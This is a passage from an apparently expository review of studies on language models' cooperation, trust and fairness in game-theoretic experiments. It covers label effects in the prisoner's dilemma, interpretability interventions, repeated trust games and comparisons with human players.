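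In the other 42 games, the models seem to lack the competence to find equilibria. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim otherwise, attributing the larger models' failure to play the equilibrium to "a word-triggered circuit rather than missing competence". If they were right, the models should have found equilibria once the words were removed. But Qwen2.5-72B came within a distance of 0.1 of an equilibrium in only 42% of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. No model came that close in any of the twelve games where the only equilibrium requires each player to randomise.

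### The choice from layer to layer

The researchers used the logit lens to track the choice through the models' layers. They wrote 50 prompts for the named game, each with an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players had always defected. At each layer, they compared only the scores of the two action words, "Cooperate" and "Defect". A reading of 0.9 therefore means "Cooperate" is nine times as likely as "Defect", even if the model is unlikely to write either.

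In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, "Defect" was ahead through layer 23. The reading for "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the last layer. The other two models have 80 layers and also showed a late rise, to 0.970 at layer 77. Llama-3-70B ended at 0.821. Qwen2.5-72B leaned strongly towards "Defect" in its middle layers, where the reading fell to 0.131, and ended at 0.589.

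Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a "cooperative override". They argue that the size of the final drop tracks how each model plays when it reasons step by step, as these 50 prompts asked it to do. The table shows each model's final reading beside the approximate cooperation rate that follows from its Nash distance.

| | Highest late reading | Final reading | Cooperation with step-by-step reasoning |
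|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.952 | 0.393 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 | 0.589 | about 15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.970 | 0.821 | 0% |

The claimed match depends on a mistake. The paper describes Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but 0.00 means constant defection, as the paper states elsewhere. The model with the highest final reading cooperated least. The readings fit the one-word answers better, because there the two models that ended above 0.5 cooperated and the one that ended below it defected. With only three models, however, the lone defector would have the lowest reading one time in three by chance.

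The readings also don't match behaviour within Llama-3-8B. In all four versions that kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", the final reading was between 0.359 and 0.393, while the model's cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%. When "Circle" and "Square" replaced those words, the final reading fell to 0.150, although the model cooperated 72% of the time.

The invented histories probably explain part of this mismatch. The lens prompts always showed a record of defection, whereas two copies that start by cooperating soon have a record of cooperation in their prompts. The lens prompts also left out the formatting that marks a user's message to an assistant, and they included an instruction to think before answering. Llama-3-8B's most likely continuation began "Please respond with your answer", so the lens compared two words that the model was not about to write.

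Still, the lens provides some evidence that the labels affect the model's computation. The late rise appeared in Llama-3-8B whenever the prompt contained "Cooperate" and "Defect", with or without the game's name. It did not appear when the labels were "Circle" and "Square", either in the original game or in six of the random games. In those six, the shape of the curve depended on which label the prompt listed first.

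It is less clear where the tendency comes from. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had no post-training. Its reading passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99, and did not fall at the end. They infer that the tendency comes from ordinary human writing and that post-training restrains it. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and uses an older set of prompts, which they have since replaced because the readings it produced varied with the sample. They also did not have the base model play the game.

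### Attempts to control the choice

To test what causes the preference, the researchers also intervened in Llama-3-8B. They began with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They chose the five heads that drew most on the opponent's past moves and set their output to zero, a procedure called ablation. Removing any one of them changed the reading for "Cooperate" by at most 0.072, and removing all five changed it by 0.041. Removing all 32 heads in one layer changed it by 0.220, which confirmed that the procedure worked. (In an earlier version of the paper, a coding error meant that the ablations had never taken effect.)

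The researchers conclude that the override is spread across the network. But they tested only five of the model's 1,024 heads, chosen for their link to the opponent's moves. If the words trigger cooperation, heads that respond to the action labels in the rules would be more natural candidates.

Adding multiples of a steering vector from layer 22 at three layers had a much larger effect. At −5 times the vector, the reading for "Defect" rose from 0.607 to 0.995, and the model still wrote fluently. At +15, the reading for "Cooperate" reached 0.974, but the text was already visibly worse at +10.

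Clamping is a more precise intervention. Let h be the residual stream at one token and v the steering vector, scaled to length 1. The product h·v measures how far the stream extends in the direction of v. Clamping replaces that amount with a chosen value, c, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged:

h′ = h + (c − h·v)v.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this at layer 22, only at the last token of the prompt. As they raised c from −30 to +30 in twenty settings, the reading for "Cooperate" rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent. So this one direction can control the model's leaning on these prompts.

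A direction that represents cooperation should turn up again when it is extracted from new examples. Researchers tried this with three new sets of prompts, and the resulting vectors were nearly identical to one another but almost at right angles to the original. They also tried three random directions. The table shows the reading for "Cooperate" at the two extreme clamp values; without intervention, it is 0.393.

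| Direction | c = −30 | c = +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| New extraction A | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| New extraction B | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| New extraction C | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random A | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random B | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random C | 0.858 | 0.038 |

None of the newly extracted vectors could reliably make the model favour cooperation. The researchers argue that clamping distinguishes the original direction from others, but the results for random directions weaken this argument. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so Random C can be reversed, which gives a range from 0.038 to 0.858, nearly as wide as the original's. The original may still be unusual in how smoothly it changes the choice, but this can't be checked because the paper reports only the extremes for the random directions.

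The vector's effect in the stag hunt raises further doubt. In this game, two players each earn 4 if both hunt a stag, a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, and hunting a hare always pays 3. Hunting the stag is the cooperative choice because it pays only if the other player joins in. The vector that pushed the model towards "Cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma pushed it towards the hare, so the vector does not represent a general willingness to cooperate.

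### Cooperation without the familiar labels

The relabelling test covered four older models, and other experiments have given mixed results. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, kept the labels but swapped their outcomes. In the usual game, each prisoner serves one year if both cooperate and three if both defect. In the swapped version, "cooperate" shortens a player's own sentence at the other's expense. GPT-4o and a small model from the French company Mistral, both from 2024, chose "cooperate" in the first round of all 20 runs under each set of rules. Their reasoning cited tit for tat, a well-known strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, but did not account for the label's reversed meaning.

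When Ong called the actions X and Y and removed the prison story, both models adapted to the swap, and in 70% to 100% of runs they picked the action that was cooperative under their rules. Familiar words can therefore mislead a model about which action is cooperative, but these two models cooperated without them.

Newer models differ widely in how much they cooperate when the options have neutral names. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on repeated games with randomly chosen letters as labels. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, a successor to one of the models in the relabelling test, cooperated in only 14% of rounds after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected. The strongest models played only against programmed opponents,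 with one trial of each combination, so these rates are not exactly comparable. But the wide range rules out the idea that models cooperate only when a prompt uses the word.

However, models may still use the familiar words when the labels are neutral. Affonso's prisoner's dilemma used the standard payoffs, and some models wrote about cooperating and defecting even though the prompt offered only two letters. Ong likewise found that GPT-4o inferred that Y meant cooperation. A model can introduce these words while reasoning, so relabelling is a cleaner test for models that answer immediately. Unusual payoffs would make the game harder to recognise.

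A prompt that contains only payoffs seems to encourage defection. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with no story, and the vast majority of the models defected. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories also made models more self-interested. A table of numbers may itself be a familiar cue that the task calls for calculation.

The size of the payoffs can also affect cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found little effect in the larger models when they doubled the payoffs and added 1, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found no qualitative change after multiplying payoffs by 3 or 10. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range, from one hundredth to a thousand times the original payoffs. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and it mostly defected when the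 payoffs were very small, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied by only 8 percentage points. The largest changes came with fractional payoffs, which the other two studies did not use.

Han and colleagues also found that a word can have the opposite of its intended effect. They called the actions Option A and Option B, set the game in a police interrogation, and told each model either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B cooperated more when told they were selfish, by about 30 and 68 percentage points respectively, at all but the smallest payoffs. The researchers could not explain this. Possibly, a "cooperative" suspect is one who helps the police, which in this game would mean betraying the other prisoner.

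### Wording in dictator games

The dictator game has no standard action labels comparable to "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it shows whether wording also affects generosity. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), Ma had ten models play the game 10,000 times each. Each trial used a random persona, a sum between $10 and $100, and a recipient described as a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the player would meet afterwards. The player could only give money in half of the designs and could also take it in the rest.

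Ma compared the effects of 14 factors with earlier findings about people, though those findings are mixed on the direction of two of the effects. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human findings on ten factors, and GPT-4o matched them on two. The factors often affected models from the same family differently. An introverted persona made Llama 3.1 405B give less, as introverted people do, but made the 70B version give more. Most models gave either nothing or half. Ma says people's choices are more spread out, though about half of the participants in the six-country study by Kovacs and colleagues also gave exactly half.

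Ma concluded that how closely a model resembles people depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, with no clear pattern. Changing the social situation had more consistent effects. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet later, and seven gave less when they could also take money. Unlike a neutral label for the same action, these changes give a player a real reason to act differently. The ten models are now old, and in 2026 Ma moved on to intervening on a model's internal state to change how much it gives.

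### Named games in human experiments

People also respond to familiar words. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites several experiments in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game" or the "Stock Market Game". However, *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) found that women were highly sensitive to such a change of name in a game played once, while men were not.

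*Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) reports the closest human counterpart to the relabelling test. Some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and others between "A" and "B", for the same small amounts of real money. Each participant played once with each of 20 partners. Among 98 people who could pay to punish a partner but could not be punished themselves, the labels made no difference to cooperation. Among 93 others whose partners punished cheating, the moral labels slightly increased cooperation.

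The larger models' drop from always cooperating to cooperating about half the time is far bigger than this. But the designs differ, and playing 50 rounds against a copy can magnify a small difference in the opening move, because each player responds to the other's last move.

The name of a game may affect people mainly by changing what they expect the other player to do. Someone who expects a partner in a "Community Game" to cooperate has more reason to cooperate too. If so, the name should matter less when the partner's choice is not in doubt, and Mieth and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this. *Do people care about social context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea with dictator games, in which the other player makes no choice. In three large experiments, changing the social description of the game did not affect how much people gave.

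Researchers could run the same check on a language model by telling it what its partner has already chosen, then asking it to pick between "Cooperate" and "Defect" or between "Circle" and "Square". If the familiar labels only change what the model expects its partner to do, its choices should be the same under both sets of labels. Any remaining difference would mean that the labels influence the choice in some other way.

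## Whether human-like trust lasts in repeated games and newer models

Most of the comparisons so far use a single decision. When the same two players meet again, each can reward or punish the other for earlier behaviour, so a model could match people in the first round and differ from them by the tenth. Xie and colleagues' GPT-4 personas mostly behaved like human pairs in repeated games, but newer models reportedly did not.

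If players care only about money and know that there will be ten rounds, game theory predicts no trust or cooperation. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in round ten, because a partner has no later round in which to reward it. Both players can foresee this, so they gain nothing by cooperating in round nine either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Yet in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 10% to 20% of people cooperate in the final round, according to the research that Affonso cites.

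### Ten rounds with a programmed receiver

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had six models play the sender in ten rounds of the trust game. The receiver was a program that returned a fixed share of the tripled money, which was nothing, half or all of it. The model got a new $10 each round, and its prompt stated how many rounds remained, that the receiver was the same throughout, and how much the receiver had returned on average. The prompt also gave the model the objective of being helpful, maximising profit or seeking risk.

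Li and colleagues report each model's earnings as a share of the most it could have earned, and the amounts sent follow from these shares. If s is the total sent over ten rounds and r is the share returned, the sender ends with

100 − s + 3rs.

If the receiver returns half, the sender earns 100 + 0.5s dollars, where s is the total sent, up to a maximum of $150. When told to maximise profit, DeepSeek-R1 earned 90% of the maximum, or $135, so it sent a total of $70, or $7 a round. The table gives the approximate amount sent per round for four of the models.

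| Objective | Share returned | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | None | $0.7 | $0.6 | $0 | $0 |
| | Half | $7.0 | $4.9 | $0 | $0 |
| | All | $6.3 | $5.5 | $0 | $1.0 |
| Be helpful | None | $0.8 | $1.0 | $0.4 | $0.8 |
| | Half | $9.1 | $5.5 | $6.7 | $9.4 |
| | All | $8.5 | $6.1 | $6.9 | $9.4 |
| Seek risk | None | $4.3 | $4.0 | $8.7 | $10 |
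| | Half | $9.7 | $8.5 | $9.4 | $10 |
| | All | $9.7 | $8.5 | $9.6 | $10 |

Li and colleagues say that o1-mini and o3-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, show a "collapse" of trust. When told to maximise profit, these models sent almost nothing, even to a receiver that returned everything. The older GPT-4o-mini sent about $5 to receivers that returned money, close to what people usually send.

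Li and colleagues attribute the two newer models' behaviour to confusing profit maximisation with short-term self-interest. In one excerpt of its reasoning, o1-mini treated the game as "one-shot" and concluded that it should keep everything because the receiver would do the same. DeepSeek-R1 started from the same argument but then considered sending a small amount to "test the waters". The researchers see forward planning and early signs of theory of mind in this. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think and intend.

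The results for the other objectives make this explanation less convincing. When told to be helpful, o3-mini sent $9.4 a round to receivers that returned money and only $0.8 to the one that did not, so it could learn from a partner's record. When told to seek risk, it sent everything in every round, even to a receiver that never returned anything. It seems to have treated the instructions to maximise profit and to seek risk as nearly fixed rules.

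Under the profit objective, such a rule also keeps the sender from learning whether the receiver is honest, because a sender that sends nothing gets nothing back either way. Sending $1 in the first round would have cost at most $1. If the receiver then returned half of the tripled money, sending $10 in each of the other nine rounds would have earned an extra $45.

DeepSeek-R1's higher earnings do not make it more human-like. With receivers that returned money, it sent $6 to $7 a round when maximising profit and about $9 when being helpful, more than people usually send. Li and colleagues did not test people over the same ten rounds with the same objectives, and people might well send less if an experimenter told them to maximise profit.

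### Six families of games

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, is the broadest early study of repeated play. It appeared in 2025 but tested five older models: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It used 144 games in which two players each choose between two options, labelled J and F. Each model played ten rounds against every other model and against a copy of itself, at temperature 0. In each round, the model saw the full history of earlier rounds and answered with a single letter.

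A model's score is its total points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its interest. The table shows the scores for GPT-4, which did best overall, and the average for all five models.

| Family | What the players face | GPT-4 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | The best choice for each player also suits the other | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both lose if both defect | 0.87 | 0.82 |
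| Unfair | One player can always win by playing well | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Cyclic | No pair of choices is stable | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Biased | Both gain by matching, but they prefer different options | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-best | Both do better by settling for their second-best outcome | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The models scored well in the prisoner's dilemma family and worse in games that require players to coordinate. But the score counts a player's own points, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the player cooperated. In the most closely studied prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Exploiting a cooperator in every round would therefore score 1.00, while mutual cooperation in every round would score only 0.80.

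### A partner that defects once

To test forgiveness, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest. GPT-4 scored 90 points, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the program immediately. The program scored 10 points instead of 82, so the pair's total was 100 instead of 154.

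GPT-4 mostly kept its grudge when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the units of payment and the story around the game. When they told it in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. It began to cooperate again only when they told it that its partner could make mistakes. People respond to that information the same way, at least in games without a fixed end.

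GPT-4's play against individual partners does not fit well with Akata and colleagues' description of it as selfish. It cooperated in all ten rounds with every partner that did the same, including a copy of itself, even though defecting in the last round would have earned it two extra points at no risk. Their other description, unforgiving, fits better, because GPT-4 played much like grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

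People often cooperate more when further rounds are likely, but GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. In earlier trust experiments with GPT models, Li and colleagues also found that replacing the known number of rounds with a chance of the game stopping at any point did not significantly change how much the models sent.

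### Taking turns

The best-known coordination game in the study is Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple can go to a football match or the ballet. If both go to the match, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both go to the ballet, the points are reversed. If they go separately, neither gets anything. People who play repeatedly often learn to alternate between the two events, which gives each player 85 points over ten rounds.

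When GPT-4 played a program that alternated, it chose its own favourite every time. The two matched in only half of the rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points, 35 fewer than it could have. This result poorly fits the description given by Eric Schulz, one of the researchers, who said in Helmholtz Munich's *AI Meets Game Theory* that the model sometimes seemed "almost too rational for its own good".

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round five onwards, and from round three when it was only observing the game. They then had it make a prediction before each choice, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in round five and matched the program in 80% of rounds, which would earn it 71 points. GPT-4 could evidently predict its partner's moves without this prompt, but it used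 those predictions only when the prompt made prediction a separate step.

### GPT-4 with human players

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of each game for small payments. They told participants that each opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but every participant played GPT-4, either in its ordinary form or with the added prediction step. In Battle of the Sexes, people who played the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly and people's scores did not change. People were also more likely to think this version was human.

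These results show that a small change to the prompt can make a model a better partner. However, no two participants played each other, so there is no human baseline for judging whether GPT-4 became as cooperative as a person or more so. The participants' guesses are weak evidence that its play became human-like, because people may take any accommodating partner for a human.

### Longer games and assigned characters

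Ten rounds may be too few to establish a lasting pattern. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a program that cooperated at random. The program's probability of cooperating was fixed within each game, and the researchers varied it from 0 to 1 between games. To check that the models understood the game, they first quizzed them on the rules and the history of play.

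Llama 2's cooperation depended on how much of the game's history Fontana and colleagues included in its prompt. With the full history, it learned within about ten rounds to defect against a partner that always defected, but its cooperation then rose again, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The renewed cooperation therefore probably came from a failure to handle a long prompt rather than from growing forgiveness, and the researchers used the shorter history in the rest of the study.

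In the main experiment, Llama 2 mostly defected against partners that cooperated less than about 60% of the time, but was very forgiving of those that cooperated more. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually with its partner's, and it never cooperated fully. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with any partner that ever defected, but nearly always with one that never did. Grim trigger, a strategy of never cooperating again after the partner's first defection, would produce a similar jump. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, the first defection comes after ten rounds on average, so a player using this strategy would cooperate in only about 10 of the 100 rounds.

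Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as a typical person. The comparison is loose, because their human data come from earlier experiments in which people played other people, often in games with no fixed end. The programmed partner's choices also didn't depend on what the model did, so defecting in every round earned the most, and forgiveness could not make the partner more likely to cooperate.

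How much GPT-3.5 cooperates also depends on the character it is assigned. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) had it play a dictator game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma as characters such as a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader". The model gave and cooperated most as altruistic and cooperative characters, least as competitive and selfish ones, and an intermediate amount with no character. As altruistic and cooperative characters, it also responded to its opponents' behaviour.

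The results convincingly supported only three of Phelps and Russell's ten hypotheses, and the three versions of GPT-3.5 they used behaved somewhat differently. One of the three was that repetition increases cooperation, but the single-round game was a dictator game and the repeated one a prisoner's dilemma, so the difference in cooperation may come from the change of game rather than from repetition. The firmer finding is that a short description can make the same model generous or selfish, as the assigned objective did in Li and colleagues' study.

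### Models released up to early 2026

All of these models are now old, and the most extensive newer evidence comes from Affonso's repeated games. The table shows how often five models cooperated at the start and end of ten-round games, and how they responded to their partner's last move. The rates pool results from ten games, four of which are prisoner's dilemmas.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
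|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% | 72% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Most of the newer models that cooperate at all still almost always defect right after their partner does, as GPT-4 did. It is harder to tell whether they then keep defecting permanently, because tit for tat and grim trigger both defect immediately after a defection and differ only once the partner starts to cooperate again. Opus 4.6 cooperates 93% of the time after its partner cooperates, which suggests that it usually resumes cooperating, so it seems closer to tit for tat than GPT-4 was.

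Affonso classifies Google's newest models as grudge-holders and most of Anthropic's as reciprocators, partly because Anthropic's models forgive more often. The forgiveness rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 are based on about 5 cooperative choices in 181 and 8 in 179, a difference too small to support separate categories.

The difference matters most with a partner that will cooperate again if the other player does. Suppose a partner defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Over ten rounds, a player that opens with cooperation and never forgives the defection earns 13 points. A player that uses tit for tat earns 25, because the two take turns defecting. A player that ignores the first defection and keeps cooperating earns 27.

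The models' behaviour in the last round now varies much more. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost always defect when their partner can no longer retaliate, more often than people do. Opus 4.6 cooperates 57% of the time, well above the human 10% to 20%. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation in itself, but accepts that it may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. The second explanation is enough to account for the figure. Opus 4.6's usual responses would produce a 57% rate if 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, so it may have played the last round like any other.

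Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Cooperation in OpenAI's Mini line fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations, while its larger model fell from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Defection rose from about 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 94% in GPT-5 Mini, a large increase but much smaller than the 33-fold one that Affonso warns a company would see after upgrading from the first to the second.

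Trust varies as widely as cooperation. Affonso's trust index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the trust game, its repeated version and a game between an employer and a worker. GPT-5 Nano scores 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.66. The eight OpenAI models average 0.40, and the seven other than Nano average about 0.45. OpenAI's later models therefore do not generally show the collapse that Li and colleagues observed, at least when the prompt assigns no objective. DeepSeek's two models average 0.41, about the same as OpenAI's.

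High trust also doesn't always come with high cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.59 for trust, above the average for Anthropic's models, but cooperates only 20% of the time. A model that resembles people in a trust game may therefore behave quite differently from them in a prisoner's dilemma.

It is unclear whether newer models have learned to take turns. Affonso reports coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85, but these rates combine several games, including one in which one player wins by not matching the other's choice. The study also predates GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

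### A matched experiment

None of these studies gave people and models the same repeated game under the same conditions. Cera Palatsi and colleagues came closest with the games from the Barcelona festival, but each game lasted one round. Researchers could extend this approach to a repeated trust game. People and current models would read the same instructions, without an assigned character or objective, and play with the same programmed receivers. One would always return half, one would return nothing, and one would betray the sender once and then return half again. Pairs of people would also play each other to provide the missing baseline, and some participants would play for imaginary money, as the models do.

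The comparison would need to cover individual players as well as averages. The earlier analysis of the Barcelona data sorted people into several types, including 30% who tried to stay ahead of their opponent and 17% who always cooperated. A model that repeated the average person's choices would match none of these types and probably respond to betrayal differently from most of them.

Changing the probability of another round would test whether players look ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma with Akata and colleagues' payoffs, let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round, and suppose the partner never forgives. Cooperating throughout earns 8/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now earns 10, followed by 5 in each later round, or 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well if

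8 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 5δ, so δ ≥ 0.4.

Researchers could compare a repeated game with δ at 0.2 to one with δ at 0.8. Earlier experiments suggest that people should cooperate more in the second, and a model that trusts for similar reasons should too. Running the same test on each new model would show whether a match with human behavior still holds.

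## Whether models judge partners as people do

The programmed receivers in those repeated games had a record of play but no name, age or job. People often know something about a partner before the first exchange, and that knowledge affects how much they trust the partner. Some models respond to such details too. In the first trust-game study, most models sent more to women, and Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 expected warm senders to get more back than cold ones.

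Researchers use the word "trust" for two things. Trust in an answer means believing what someone says, which depends largely on whether they know the subject. Trust in goodwill means risking a loss that depends on how someone behaves, as a sender does in the trust game. A patient may believe a doctor's diagnosis and still refuse to lend the doctor money, so a model could resemble people in one kind of trust but not the other.

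### Competence, benevolence and integrity

Lerman and Dover (2025) made the broadest comparison with people in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*. They wrote 144 descriptions of people who differed in competence, benevolence (whether they mean well), integrity (whether they keep to their principles), age, religion and gender. Five models judged each description 12 times in each of five scenarios, which included a loan, a donation and a trip, for a total of 43,200 simulations. About 1,000 people also took part, roughly 200 per scenario.

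The study mainly measures trust in a borrower's goodwill, but repayment also depends on the borrower's ability to repay. The model only gives advice, such as how much to lend, so it has nothing of its own at stake.

Lerman and Dover predicted each decision from the rater's own scores for the three traits, in a regression of this form:

trust = a + b₁ × competence + b₂ × benevolence + b₃ × integrity + effects of age, religion and gender.

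Each b is the change in trust associated with a one-point increase in that trait, measured in dollars for loans and donations. In most combinations of model and scenario, the trait scores strongly predicted trust, and the researchers conclude that models form trust in broadly the same way as people. In some combinations, neither the traits nor the demographic details predicted trust well.

Models differ from people mainly in applying their judgements more mechanically. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* describes the models as consistent but "more rigid, less nuanced" than people. Two statistics are relevant to this difference. The correlation between a rater's scores for different traits is high if a good overall impression raises all of them (a halo effect). R², the share of the variation in trust that the regression explains, is high if the rater's decisions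 follow almost entirely from the trait scores.

However, a high R² can also come from comparing one model with many people. Suppose that people and the model weigh the traits identically, and that the traits produce a variance of 1 in the decisions of each. If differences between people add another 1, their R² is 50%. If the model's randomness adds only 0.1, its R² is 1/1.1, or 91%. The model would look more rigid even though its weights were the same. It would be fairer to have each person judge many descriptions and to fit a separate regression to each person.

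### Age, religion and gender

Some models also recommended different treatment for people of different ages, religions or genders, especially in the financial scenarios. The regression can understate this bias because it holds constant the trait scores that the model itself gave. Suppose a model rates older applicants half a point lower on competence, and each point of competence adds $1,000 to a loan. Older applicants then get $500 less, but the regression attributes the whole difference to competence rather than age.

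It is also hard to tell whether models are more biased than people, because the human samples are much smaller. If 100 people judge a man and 100 judge a woman, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. With 1,728 independent model runs, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13. The runs are not fully independent, since each description appears 12 times, but a bias that is statistically significant in a model could still be just as large in people and go undetected. The models are also old, with the results for loans, donations and trips coming partly from Gemini 2 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

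### A partner's record

Models respond to how a partner behaves as well as to how the partner is described. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that models in its experiments cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation, played generously or displayed positive emotion. This agrees with research on people, which the study uses for comparison and not as a standard that models should meet.

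The way a partner is described can affect how much a model sends, even when the partner has a good record. Kumar and colleagues showed their retrained copies of Qwen3 32B ten earlier exchanges in which the receiver had returned plenty of money. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users of AI assistants sent $7.3 to a receiver described as a person, but $3.7 to one described as an AI-assistant user. The copy trained on documents about helpful users sent about $8.6 to each.

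Both copies still expected about $15 back if they sent the AI-assistant user the full $10. A sender who believed this forecast and cared only about money would have sent everything. A low forecast alone therefore does not explain the first copy's caution, just as the odds alone do not explain people's reluctance to risk betrayal.

### Experts, friends and other models

Trust in an answer, by contrast, depends most on the source's expertise. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. They told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. This answer was right half the time, whatever its supposed source.

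The models were Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows how often they gave the wrong answer when nine others had supposedly given it.

| | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Without any added answers, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Adding answers from nine other models raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points, and adding answers from nine experts raised it by about 25. The effect of nine friends was within 2 points of the effect of nine other models.

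Bajaj and Tiganj then had one human and one language model disagree. When the human was an expert, the tested models changed their original answer on about 7% of the reading and reasoning questions and 13% of the moral ones, compared with about 4% and 10% when the human was a friend. When they changed their answer, they moved toward the expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, but toward the friend's only 28% to 40% of the time.

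Each question appeared twice, with the two sources swapping answers, so each source opposed the model's original answer once. To make the percentages easier to interpret, the next table converts them into the approximate share of these disagreements in which the model switched to the opposing source's answer.

| | Reading | Reasoning | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opposes, other model agrees | 13% | 13% | 21% |
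| Other model opposes, expert agrees | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Friend opposes, other model agrees | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Other model opposes, friend agrees | 5% | 5% | 14% |

The models therefore favour human experts, not humans in general. Deferring to experts is reasonable, because a model given one question at a time has no evidence that these experts are right only half of the time. If anything, the models deferred too little to the group of nine experts. A model that is right 89% of the time has odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of its own answer. If nine experts judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their agreement favours their answer by (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,000 to 1. Real experts often share mistakes, which weakens this argument but probably does not reverse it.

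People also give more weight to experts and to larger groups, though Bajaj and Tiganj did not test people on these questions. The models they tested may have learned to do this from human writing, or from post-training that rewards following the prompt.

### Ratings and bets

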